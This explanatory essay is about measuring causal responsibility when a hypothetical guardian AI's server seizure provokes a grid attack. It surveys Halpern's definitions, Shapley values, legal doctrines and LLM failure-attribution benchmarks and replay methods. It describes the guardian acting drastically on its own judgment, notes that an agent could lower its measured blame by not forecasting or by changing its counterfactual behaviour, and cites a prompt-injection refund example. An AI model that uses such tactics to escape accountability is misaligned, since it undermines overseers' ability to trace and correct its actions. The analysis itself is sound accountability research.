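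Even if one side's strikes reliably predict the other's attacks, that doesn't prove the strikes provoked the attacks. A side may strike because it expects an attack, and the strike then helps to predict an attack that was already planned and that it didn't cause. A guardian would often produce this pattern, because it is supposed to act on early signs of danger. Strikes may also provoke attacks without helping to predict them, since people may wait months to retaliate, or wait for different lengths of time. All these results describe average patterns over years, so they can't show why any particular attack happened.

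Discover's *Israel and Palestine Are Both Fighting Back* argues that day-to-day changes in violence can't settle who was to blame, because that is a historical, political and ethical question. It notes that the Allies were on the offensive for the second half of the Second World War but were still fighting a defensive war.

The people involved are not reliable judges of provocation either. In *An eye for an eye* (2010), a university press release about the study, Kanwisher says that people tend to explain their own behaviour by their situation and other people's by their character. Each side can therefore see itself as a victim only responding to violence, and overlook its part in provoking it. A guardian's action log could give the same one-sided impression, because it would list a detected threat before every seizure. Every seizure would then look like a response, even those that provoked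 the next threat.

For a single attack, it may be more useful to know when the hackers learned of the seizure than when it happened. Suppose the guardian seized the servers on Monday, but the hackers blamed a fault until they read the guardian's notice on Thursday. If their messages show that they began planning the attack on Tuesday, the seizure did not provoke the plan, even though it came first. If they began planning an hour after reading the notice, provocation is much more likely.

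## How much did each contributing cause contribute?

Suppose an investigator finds that the guardian AI provoked the hackers in the grid example, who began planning their attack an hour after they read the notice of the seizure. The investigator also finds that the hackers got through the single gateway with its factory password, which a maintenance contractor had forgotten to change, and that no second group was waiting. The grid-wide danger depended on four things: the seizure (S), the gateway (G), the hackers' willingness to commit a crime (H) and the unchanged password (N).

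Without any one of these four causes, there would have been no grid-wide danger, so each passes the but-for test and is an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. The guardian was a cause, but so was a contractor who forgot a password. The operators may have to compensate the grid's customers, claim some of the money back from the contractor and decide how far to restrict the guardian, so they will probably ask what percentage each cause contributed. Several methods produce such percentages, but they often disagree because they measure different things.

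### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) explains it with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, each voter seems less responsible for the victory than if the candidate had won 6–5. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event. In the 6–5 election, every winning vote was already decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides first, so each voter's degree is 1/6. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

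The measure uses the earlier Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets an investigator imagine that other people voted differently. Halpern adds that the imagined situation must be at least as normal as the actual one. Under his 2015 definition, no single voter is a cause of the 11–0 victory, but any six voters together are. Dividing 1 by the size of that group again gives 1/6.

In the case with the contractor, all four causes have degree 1, because the danger already depended on each of them. The degrees measure how close each event came to being decisive, rather than its share of the total, so they don't add up to 1 and can't distinguish the guardian's contribution from the contractor's when both were essential.

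The degrees are more informative when there is a backup. In the original grid example with a second group ready to attack (R = 1), the gateway's degree is 1, but the seizure's degree depends on which scenarios the investigator is willing to imagine. Holding the second group's attack at its actual value of 0 changes nothing that happened, so the seizure's degree is 1. But this requires imagining a group that is ready to attack and, for no reason, doesn't. An investigator who finds that too abnormal has to suppose that the second group was never ready, which is one change and gives the seizure a degree of 1/2. Halpern reaches the same two values for Suzy's throw at the bottle.

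Halpern admits that the definition is "naive". In one of his examples, one voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both back the winner. The smaller voter is not a cause if nobody can split their votes, but has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if they can. That degree would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had a single vote and the other had 1,000. Halpern considers counting how many of the possible changes would make the smaller voter decisive, which gives 3/8. He also considers weighting the voters, though somebody would have to choose the weights. He cites experiments suggesting that people judge responsibility roughly as the definition does, and later work suggesting that they also consider how many routes lead to a situation where the event is decisive.

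### Blame and what the guardian knew

Chockler and Halpern treat the facts as known when they calculate an agent's degree of responsibility. To account for what the agent knew, they use a separate measure, the degree of blame. For each situation the agent considers possible, they multiply the agent's degree of responsibility by the situation's probability, then add up the results. In Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

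Suppose the gateway was in place, the guardian saw no sign of a second group, and it thought there was a 10% chance that the hackers would respond to a seizure by attacking the grid. Its degree of blame for the seizure would be 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If it had never considered retaliation, its degree of blame would be 0. Under this measure, as under Ferzan's rule for provocateurs, the guardian would therefore benefit from not making forecasts.

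Halpern's definition also allows blame to be measured relative to what an agent should have known. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure has no blame relative to what he believed, but a great deal relative to what he should have found out. If a competent forecast from the guardian's own data would have put the probability of retaliation at 60%, the guardian's degree of blame relative to that forecast is 0.6. The gap between 0.1 and 0.6 may be more useful to operators than either figure, because it suggests that the guardian's forecasting needs improvement.

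### The Shapley value

Unlike these two measures, the Shapley value divides a fixed total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. To apply it to a danger, an investigator lists the actions to compare and imagines adding them one at a time to a world without any of them. The investigator credits each action with the change in the danger when it is added. Since that credit depends on the order, the investigator averages each action's credit over every possible order.

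The table does this for the original grid example, without the contractor and with the same equations as before.

| Order of adding the actions | S adds (R = 0) | G adds (R = 0) | S adds (R = 1) | G adds (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, then G | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G, then S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

If there is no second group, the danger appears only when both actions are present. Whichever action comes last gets all the credit, so each gets one half on average over the two possible orders. If a second group is ready, the gateway produces the danger whether or not the guardian seizes anything, so the gateway gets all the credit and the seizure gets none.

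The seizure is still an actual cause when R = 1, because it provoked the attack that occurred. Like the but-for test, the Shapley value depends on whether any grid-wide danger would have arisen, not on which group attacked. A share of zero therefore does not mean that the guardian provoked nobody.

If the second group's readiness is added to the list, the gateway gets 2/3, and the seizure and the readiness get 1/6 each. The second group did nothing, but its readiness gets as large a share as the seizure, which set off the real attack, because either could have supplied an attacker. The calculation doesn't account for which one actually did. Halpern's definition, by contrast, counts only the seizure as a cause.

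Often nobody will know whether a second group was ready. If there is a 50% chance that one was, the seizure's average share is 1/4, but its actual share is either 1/2 or 0. A report should therefore give both values and the probability along with the average.

The shares also depend on how the investigator draws up the list. In the case with the contractor, where all four causes were necessary, an equal split is the only possible Shapley result, but the guardian's total still varies:

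| What the investigator lists | The guardian's total share |
|---|---|
| The guardian as one party, the hackers, the contractor | 1/3 |
| Seizure, gateway, hackers' willingness, password | 1/2 |
| Seizure, gateway, hackers' willingness (the password is background) | 2/3 |

All three rows describe the same events. A list of parties helps when dividing a bill, and a list of actions when deciding which of the guardian's powers to change, but neither suits every purpose.

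### Agents who respond to one another

So far the seizure and the gateway have been single choices. In a long chain, several agents act repeatedly and respond to what they see. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study such chains in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Their model is like the one behind agent-specific effects, except that each agent has limited information about the situation.

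One paper compares the but-for test, Halpern's 2015 definition and a new definition of its own. In an example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If he had been prevented from poisoning it the first time, he would have poisoned it the second time, so under the but-for test the cause is the combination of poisoning the water and then not poisoning it. Under Halpern's definition, the cause is the first poisoning alone, which seems right.

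Halpern's definition does worse in another example. A bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine, and a watching assassin poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, and the victim dies from the wine. If the poison is held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause. But the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome, because the assassin would have switched drinks. Triantafyllou and colleagues add that considering normality does not fix this case.

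Their definition starts from a smallest set of actions that would have changed the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause only if its agent would have had the same information in the imagined world as in reality. Otherwise, it is a contingency, a circumstance the cause relies on. This gives the sensible answer in both examples. Applying the definition by hand to the grid example with a second group ready still identifies the seizure as a cause, and the second group's failure to attack as a contingency.

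The researchers then simulated a card game between two teams of two. In each round, the players bid cards for a prize, and the team with the higher total wins it. One team followed fixed rules, and the researchers examined 250 games that it did not win, with hands of four to eight cards, to find which plays were responsible. With six cards each, the two teammates made 12 plays. In at least half of those games, Halpern's definition treated two or more of these plays as causes that the new definition's standard would treat as contingencies. The but-for test did so for three or more plays. Correcting such violations of the standard changed the teammates' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method used to calculate responsibility.

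Those are the largest changes in any game, not typical ones, and the researchers chose the standard and built it into their own definition. The simulation shows that the choice of definition can matter a great deal, but it can't show that theirs is right. Even a five-card game that ended 0–0 had 19 combinations of cause and contingency, and the larger share of responsibility moved from one teammate to the other as the method included more of them. The researchers also knew every player's rules and every chance event, and found the causes by exhaustive search. Someone investigating a guardian AI would have none of these advantages, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a guardian AI.

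The most important finding for a guardian concerns the assassin with two chances. If he had planned to poison the water only once, his degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's method would be 1. Because he would have tried again, two of his choices have to change to save the victim, so his degree falls to 1/2 even though he was more determined. A guardian that seized the servers on Monday, but would otherwise have done so on Tuesday, would get the same reduction. An agent can therefore lower its measured responsibility by changing what it would have done otherwise.

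Triantafyllou and colleagues remove the discount by not counting an agent's own contingencies against its responsibility, which restores the assassin's responsibility to 1. They also average over all the causes an agent took part in, using weights the investigator chooses. The correction works only if the investigator identifies the agent correctly. If another copy of the guardian would have made the Tuesday seizure, and the investigator treats the copies as separate agents, the discount returns.

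### How courts apportion

Courts have to decide cases even when the theory is unsettled, and many of their rules don't require calculating each cause's share. In the first two *Restatements of Torts*, influential summaries of US law, the test for liability is whether the defendant's act was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This test doesn't determine how much the defendant is liable for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it circular and vague. It was meant for cases like the two merging fires, where it works mainly by leaving judges free to follow their intuitions.

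English courts ask a similar question about "material contribution". In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker became ill from breathing silica dust, and his employer was at fault for only some of that dust. The House of Lords held the employer liable because that portion had contributed materially to the disease, although the worker could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without it.

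Contributing to a risk is a weaker causal link than contributing to the harm itself. In *Fairchild* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Medical science could not identify which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that each employer could be held liable for materially increasing the risk. In 2006, it ruled in *Barker v Corus* that each employer should pay only in proportion to its share of the risk, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months.

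The cases suggest that a trace should distinguish between increasing the risk of an attack and contributing to it. If the guardian and the contractor both stored a password carelessly, and nobody can tell whose copy the hackers stole, both increased the risk, but perhaps only one contributed to the attack. Dividing responsibility equally might be a fair way to split the bill, but it would be a misleading description of what happened.

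When several wrongdoers together cause a single harm, Anglo-American law commonly makes each liable for all of it, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them who can pay. Courts may also apportion liability between the wrongdoers, and the encyclopedia lists "strength of causal connection" as one factor alongside their degrees of fault. If a court assigns one wrongdoer 30% of the liability, that figure combines judgements about causation and fault, so it isn't a measurement of how much that wrongdoer contributed to the harm.

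*Partial Liability* (Kaiserman, 2017) proposes a different rule, under which a defendant pays only in proportion to how much their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. This seems fairer to a contractor who forgot one password. But if the hackers disappear, their share of the loss falls on the grid's customers, who did nothing wrong. The rule also requires a way to calculate the proportion.

### Kaiserman's degrees of contribution

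Kaiserman's doctoral thesis, *Cause and Context* (2016), compares causing something with surrounding a tree. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, they surround it together, and it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounds it more than Bob does. But if her arms are longer, she contributes more to the surrounding. Likewise, an event either is or isn't among the causes of an effect, but one cause can contribute more than another to the causing.

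A cause's contribution depends on how close it came to being enough by itself. For each cause, the investigator estimates the probability of the effect given that cause and the background conditions, then divides that probability by the sum of the probabilities for all the causes that acted together. *Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman, 2020) gives the example of a very drunk driver who crashes in light rain. If the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18.

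This helps with long chains, because a guardian's contribution need not shrink with every month and every step between its action and the danger. Beebee and Kaiserman compare two bombs. One has a very slow fuse and explodes days after it is lit. The other's fuse goes out seconds before lightning sets the bomb off. Lighting the slow fuse contributed more, because it made the explosion likely. Similarly, a master key that was almost certain to leak eventually could have contributed a lot to a break-in a year later.

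But the method gives odd results for habits. In the grid example with no second group, treat the hackers' willingness and the password as background, and suppose the guardian had a 30% chance of installing a single gateway, independent of whether it seizes servers.

| Chance that the guardian seizes the servers | Probability of danger given S | Probability of danger given G | Contribution of S | Contribution of G |
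|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A guardian that seizes servers at almost every opportunity gets a third of the share that a restrained guardian would get for the same seizure. The arithmetic is right, because the gateway was closer to being enough to cause the danger by itself when a seizure was nearly certain. But the smaller share would badly mislead operators who are worried about a habit of seizing servers.

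Beebee and Kaiserman accept that how much an action contributes depends on circumstances outside it. Tightening a screw on a tank contributes little to the threat the tank poses if anyone could have done it, and perhaps a lot if only one specialist could and he noticed the loose screw by luck. They also sympathise with the worry that nobody could calculate the size of these contributions in a real war. A guardian's operators would at least have logs of how often it seized servers, but not of how often hackers retaliate.

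Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, rejects degrees of causation altogether. As Beebee and Kaiserman present her argument, one can measure a cause by how close it came to being sufficient or by how close it came to being necessary, and the two measures can conflict. Suppose two groups attack the grid together. Each attack was sufficient but unnecessary if either would have been enough, and necessary but insufficient if it took both. Each attack therefore contributed more in the first case if we measure by sufficiency, but more in the second if we measure by necessity.

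Beebee and Kaiserman reply that there may be two kinds of contribution, and that sometimes there is no answer to who contributed more. This reply preserves the concept of degrees of contribution, but a percentage in a report could then mean either of two things unless the report states which kind it measures. Demirtas (2022) also defends the graded view in *Causation comes in degrees*.

### When to give a number

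A percentage is well supported when the danger has parts that can be counted. If the guardian's shutdown cut off 30 of 100 substations and the hackers cut off the other 70, the guardian caused 30% of the outage. Kaiserman distinguishes this from contributing to a single event, which has no parts to divide among its causes.

A percentage is also reasonable when people have to divide something, such as a compensation bill, and agree on the method before they know whom it favours. The percentages are then a fair way to divide it, even if they don't measure how much each cause contributed. The same method can help compare many incidents, as long as the list of causes stays the same.

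For deciding what to change, percentages can do harm. A quarter share for the factory password suggests that changing it would have removed a quarter of the danger, when it would have removed all of it. A list of causes with their roles gives operators what they need:

| Cause | Role | Without it | What operators could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seizure | Provoked the hackers | No attack | Forecast retaliation before seizing servers |
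| The single gateway | Opened a weakness | An attack, but no grid-wide danger | Restore separate controls |
| The hackers' willingness | Led them to commit the crime | No attack | Report them to the police |
| The factory password | Gave the hackers access | An attack that failed at the gateway | Check passwords before equipment goes live |

If a second group might have been ready to attack, the entry for the seizure should read "no attack, or an attack by someone else" rather than give an average share of 1/4, which would hide the two possibilities.

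## How accurately can the course of events without the guardian be estimated?

Operators who read "no attack, or an attack by someone else" will want to know how likely each is. The probability of necessity measures this for the particular case. It is the probability that the danger would not have occurred if the guardian AI had not acted, given that the AI did act and the danger did occur.

In the grid example, the guardian seized the servers, the gateway was in place, and the danger followed. Without the seizure, the danger would have arisen only if the second group was ready (R = 1). The seizure's probability of necessity is therefore 1 minus the probability that R = 1. If the probability that R = 1 is 0.3, the result is 0.7. The gateway's probability of necessity is 1, because separate controls would have prevented a grid-wide danger whichever group attacked.

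Suppose the evidence about the second group is thin, and the probability that it was ready could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The seizure's probability of necessity is then between 0.9 and 0.2. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and this range includes values on both sides of that threshold. Using the midpoint, 0.45, would give a probability of necessity of 0.55 and count narrowly against the guardian, but the evidence gives no reason to favour the midpoint.

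The calculation also assumes that the first group attacked only because of the seizure (A = S). If there is a 20% chance that it would have attacked anyway, and this is independent of whether the second group was ready, the figure of 0.7 falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

### Risk ratios and their limits

Epidemiologists can't observe what would have happened to an exposed patient without the exposure, so they compare groups. The risk ratio is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people.

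Suppose the guardian has dealt with many suspected groups of hackers. Of those whose servers it seized, 6% attacked within a month, compared with 2% of those it left alone, so the risk ratio is 3. Out of every six attacks that followed a seizure, about two would have happened anyway. The probability of necessity is 4/6, or about 0.67. In general:

Probability of necessity = 1 − 1/(risk ratio)

The result is above 0.5 whenever the risk ratio is above 2. Some American courts have therefore treated a doubled risk as a sign that a chemical more likely than not caused a particular person's illness.

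The formula holds under two conditions. First, the groups that lost their servers must have been as likely to attack as the groups that kept them, had there been no seizures. Second, a seizure must never prevent an attack that would otherwise have happened, a condition called monotonicity. Neither is plausible for a guardian, because it picks targets that look dangerous, and losing servers may frighten off some hackers while angering others.

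Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000 how much one can still conclude when these conditions fail. If only monotonicity fails, 1 − 1/(risk ratio) becomes a lower limit. Out of every 100 groups that lost their servers, six attacked, and two would have attacked without the seizure. But the seizure may have deterred those two, in which case it provoked all six attacks. The probability of necessity therefore lies between 0.67 and 1.

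When attacks are common, the upper limit matters too. If 90% of groups attack after a seizure and 60% attack without one, only 40 in every 100 would have stayed peaceful if left alone, so the seizure can have been necessary for at most 40 of the 90 attacks. The probability that it was necessary for a given attack is between 0.33 and 0.44.

If the guardian picks the more dangerous groups, its ordinary records are not enough to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose it seized the servers of 500 of 1,000 groups, and 100 of those 500 attacked, compared with 10 of the 500 it left alone. The risk ratio is 10, which suggests a probability of necessity of 0.9. Suppose the operators then run a trial in which they hold the guardian back at random, and find that 8% of such groups attack when left alone. About 80 of the 1,000 groups would then have attacked without any seizures. Ten of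 those are among the groups the guardian left alone, so the other 70 are among the groups whose servers it seized.

If seizures never deter anyone, those 70 are all among the 100 that attacked. Only 30 of those attacks depended on the seizure, so the probability of necessity is 0.3 instead of 0.9. If seizures can deter, all 70 might be among the 400 groups that lost their servers and did not attack, so the probability could be as high as 1.

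In the table, r₁ is the share of groups that attack after a seizure, and r₀ is the share that attack when the guardian chooses to leave them alone. p is the share of all groups that would attack if the guardian left every group alone. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

| Conditions | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable groups, and seizures never deter | 1 − r₀/r₁ | The same |
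| Comparable groups, but seizures may deter | 1 − r₀/r₁ | (1 − r₀)/r₁ |
| Groups not comparable, but a trial gives p | (P(attack) − p) / P(seizure and attack) | (1 − p − P(no seizure and no attack)) / P(seizure and attack) |

The trial would be hard to run because operators would have to let some suspected hackers keep their servers. Hackers also talk to one another, so seizing one group's servers could provoke another group that the guardian had left alone. Nobody appears to have calculated these limits for a guardian AI.

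The answer also depends on which past cases count as similar. Suppose half the suspects behind the 6% and 2% rates were activists and half were thieves, and that activists attacked in 10% of cases after a seizure and 2% without one, while thieves attacked in 2% of cases either way. Under the original two conditions, the probability of necessity is then 0.8 if the attackers were activists and 0 if they were thieves, rather than the overall figure of 0.67.

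### The Who&When benchmark

With software, an investigator can sometimes check more directly by running it again with one thing changed. Most research on failed AI runs has used an easier method, asking a language model to read the record and name the step that went wrong.

Such methods are usually tested on Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. It contains 184 records of failed runs by teams of AI agents trying to answer questions that required web browsing and reasoning (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *DCFA*). Software assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, and people designed the systems for the other 58. The runs with software-assembled teams have 5 to 10 steps, and those with human-designed systems have 5 to 130 (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*).

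Human annotators labelled each record with the agent responsible, the decisive step and an explanation. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, so annotators had to judge how a run that never took place would have ended.

An example in *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much judgement such estimates take. A user asks a team of agents to use Wikipedia to estimate what someone could earn by collecting bottles. A recycling expert repeatedly fails to find the price per bottle. A validation expert then works with an assumed price, and the team gives a wrong answer. Xia and colleagues treat the assumption as the decisive error. But if the recycling expert had found the price, nobody would have needed to assume one, so an annotator could reasonably have picked the earlier failure. The choice depends on whether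 "correcting" a failed search means finding the answer or just reporting that the search failed. Xia and colleagues note that annotators often disagree in this kind of work.

In the benchmark's first tests, the highest accuracy was about 54% for naming the right agent and 14% for naming the right step. Picking a step at random from a nine-step run would be right 11% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that step accuracy averaged around 15% for records of ten steps and fell to almost zero for records approaching 100 steps.

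### Results in 2026

Accuracy has since risen considerably. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave the records to recent commercial models with no special method. The best identified the right step in 52.4% of the automatically generated runs and 39.3% of the hand-crafted ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of about 63 and 28 records, so one record changes the second figure by more than three points.

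Wang and colleagues' method, DCFA, has a language model mark suspicious steps, draw a graph of which steps depended on which, and then imagine correcting the suspicious ones one at a time. In Xia and colleagues' method, AgentLocate, a language model acts as judge, several copies of the same model with different prompts criticise its answers, and the judge then trains on those criticisms. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small specialised model and passed what it flagged to a large model as hints.

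| Method | Step accuracy | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% automatically generated (GPT-5.6 Terra); 39.3% hand-crafted (Opus 4.8) | Part of the benchmark; no extra training of these models |
| DCFA (Wang and colleagues) | 53.2% automatically generated (DeepSeek-R1); 24.1% hand-crafted (GPT-5) | All 184 records; the method received the correct answer to each question |
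| AgentLocate (Xia and colleagues) | 38.1% automatically generated (Qwen-7B) | Tested on 40% of the benchmark after training on other records; no correct answers supplied |
| ASCon's hints (Jiang and colleagues) | 43.5% overall (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | All 184 records; trained on a different collection |

The test sets, models and available information differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. On the automatically generated runs, GPT-5 scored 15.9% when shown the whole record at once and 47.6% with DCFA. But the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.8% in Zheng and colleagues' tests without any such help, so better models seem to raise accuracy as much as better methods do. Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may also score higher because they saw some of its records in training.

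Most of DCFA's own gain came from the dependency graph. Imagined counterfactuals added little, at least in this form. The stage that imagines corrections raised DCFA's average over both sets from 30.1% to 32.7%, but increased the time per record from about 32 to 300 seconds.

Training helps most on familiar material. Jiang and colleagues' small model found the right step in 63.3% of 790 test runs from the collection it had trained on, but in only 20.1% of the Who&When records. Its hints still raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

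Zheng and colleagues found that small models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, and it identified the failing step in 47.6% of the automatically generated runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. Because the classifier learned from labelled records, it may have partly learned where errors tend to occur in this benchmark.

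Xia and colleagues report that methods often wrongly attribute failures to agents that check results or fetch web pages, and suggest that this is because earlier mistakes first become visible there. A guardian's earlier mistakes likewise first become visible at its detector, so a language model that reads the guardian's log could easily attribute the danger to the detector instead of to the action, months earlier, that led to it.

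### Judging a transcript and rerunning a run

All these methods work from a finished record. Xia and colleagues define the decisive step by what would happen if somebody corrected it, but say that their judge does not carry out the correction. Ma and colleagues build a statistical model from the logs, simulate the corrections in it, and report up to 36.2% step accuracy.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They cite a study that sorted failures into 14 types and found that one type, verification failures, was also frequent in successful runs.

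Pakhomov and Nijkamp give another example from their own work. In a collection of tests of unsafe agent behaviour, 84.9% of the successful attacks had reached the agent through responses from online services. This does not show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered the attack that way. After adjusting for the type of behaviour and attack, they could not tell whether service responses were more dangerous than local files. Similarly, if 85% of a guardian's actions are seizures, about 85% of attacks may follow seizures even if seizures provoke no attacks.

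They want an investigator to return the agent to a saved point, change only the thing under suspicion, and let it continue. Several existing methods do something close to this:

| Method | What it changes | Does it rerun the agents? |
|---|---|---|
| DCFA | A language model rewrites steps and predicts the new outcome | No |
| AgentLocate | A judge considers whether a corrected step would have saved the run | No |
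| DoVer | It edits a plan or message at a saved point | Yes |
| Who&When Pro | It replays the start of a run and inserts one error | Yes |
| Causal Agent Replay | It redraws one of the agent's decisions | Yes |

Who&When Pro is a newer benchmark with 12,326 labels. Its makers inserted the errors, so they know which step they changed and don't have to rely on an annotator's guess. An inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes on its own.

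### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, starts with a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision that the agent had already made. To find that decision, the method tests each step in turn:

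1. Keep everything before the step as it was.
2. Ask the same model, with the same context, to make the decision again. Its choices are partly random, so it may choose differently.
3. Let the agent continue from there, making all its later decisions afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and record how often the outcome is bad.
5. Compare that share with the actual run, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

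A complication arises because redrawing an early decision also redraws every later one. Suppose a guardian looks up who owns some servers, chooses to seize them and sends the order. The look-up has no influence, and whenever the guardian reaches the choice it seizes the servers 60% of the time. The results, with invented numbers, would be:

| Decision redrawn | Reruns that end in a seizure | Difference from the actual run |
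|---|---|---|
| Look up the owners | 60% | 40 points lower |
| Choose to seize | 60% | 40 points lower |
| Send the order | 100% | None |

The look-up seems to matter as much as the choice to seize only because every rerun from the look-up also makes that choice again. Shah addresses this with the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here that step is the choice to seize, after which making the remaining decisions again no longer changes the outcome.

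The point of commitment identified by the rule depends on how many reruns the investigator can run. If the guardian has a 1% chance of withdrawing the order at the last moment, a few dozen reruns will usually include no withdrawal. Several thousand would probably include at least one, and the point of commitment would move to when the order is sent.

A more serious limitation is that redrawing a decision compares it with the agent's own usual behaviour, so if the guardian always seizes suspicious servers, no step will appear to matter. An investigator can avoid this by using the method to force a particular action instead, such as leaving the servers alone. The method can also replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap in a different model.

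The point-of-commitment rule identifies a single step, so it doesn't suit failures that need two. For those, Shah uses the Shapley value to divide the effect on the outcome among the steps. He tested this on an artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and a third step has no effect. Redrawing both steps left a 9% chance of a bad outcome, so together they accounted for 0.91 of it. The two steps were alike, so the correct share for each was 0.455. The method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and gave the third step about zero. The single-step effects added up to more than the total.

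This shows that the method gives the right answer in a small case where the answer is known. Shah's reported validation does not include real agent failures with known causes, and his demonstrations use simulated tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah proposes measuring how often a replay reproduces the agent's original actions but reports no figure.

### Saved copies that agree with one another

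In an experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which a tool sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each state and let a fixed program, with no language model, continue from there. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in nine cases when the tool failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when it failed 20% of the time.

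The saved states did not include the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, so every copy continued with the same new numbers. The copies matched one another but not the original. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position as well, every copy matched the original. An investigator who compares reruns only with other reruns would miss this kind of error, so the investigator also needs to compare at least one unchanged rerun with the original log.

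The task ended with the same result in every case because the program retried when the tool failed. It is unknown whether such differences would change how a real AI agent behaves. With a commercial model, even a perfect copy of the environment may not give an exact replay, so an investigator may only be able to compare how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

### Why a guardian's case is harder

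One experiment comes close to testing how an agent's own earlier actions lead to a later danger. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the testers reset the software to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to continue from their own earlier work. The testers attribute 48% of the later failures to what the agents had inherited from that work.

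They could measure this because software can go back to an earlier state. In the grid example, investigators could restore the guardian to the moment before the seizure, but they could not make the hackers forget losing their servers. Rerunning the guardian with its real tools would also be dangerous, since it might seize more servers. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope.

A language model could play the hackers, but nobody knows the real hackers' policy for choosing actions. If the simulated hackers attack after every seizure, the investigator has learned how the model simulates hackers, and has put the assumption A = S back into the calculation. Estimating agent-specific effects also requires knowing the real hackers' policy.

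Editing only the guardian's memory doesn't show the full effect of an earlier action. Suppose the guardian seized a server in March, and an investigator wants to know whether this led to another seizure in August. Removing the March entry from its memory shows how much the guardian's knowledge of that seizure affected what it did in August. But the server would still be gone and its owners still angry, so the guardian would face a hostile group and have no record of why they were hostile. To find the full effect of the March seizure, the investigator would have to start the rerun in March and include everyone who reacted to the seizure.

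The accuracy figures don't apply to a guardian either. Who&When's longest runs have about 130 steps, while a busy guardian may take thousands of actions a day for months. Who&When's tasks also have correct answers, but nobody can look up the correct way to handle a suspected group of hackers. Its labels compare each step with an ideal correction, and a powerful guardian will nearly always have made a decisive error somewhere by that standard. Redrawing a decision compares the guardian with its usual behaviour, so the two approaches can disagree about the same log even if both work perfectly.

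Reruns are still useful for the part of the chain inside the guardian. Suppose an operator ordered the seizure, and the guardian always seizes the servers when it receives that order. Investigators remove the order, rerun the guardian 1,000 times with simulated tools, and find that it seizes the servers in 40% of the runs. The order's probability of necessity for the seizure is about 0.6. If the seizure's probability of necessity for the danger is 0.7, and the two are independent, the order's probability of necessity for the danger is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The order was therefore probably not necessary for the danger, even though it was probably necessary for the seizure and the seizure was probably necessary for the danger.

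More reruns would make the 0.6 more precise but not the 0.7, which depends on whether the second group was ready. If that probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, the order's probability of necessity for the danger could be anywhere from 0.54 down to 0.12.

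## Who can be trusted to carry out the trace?

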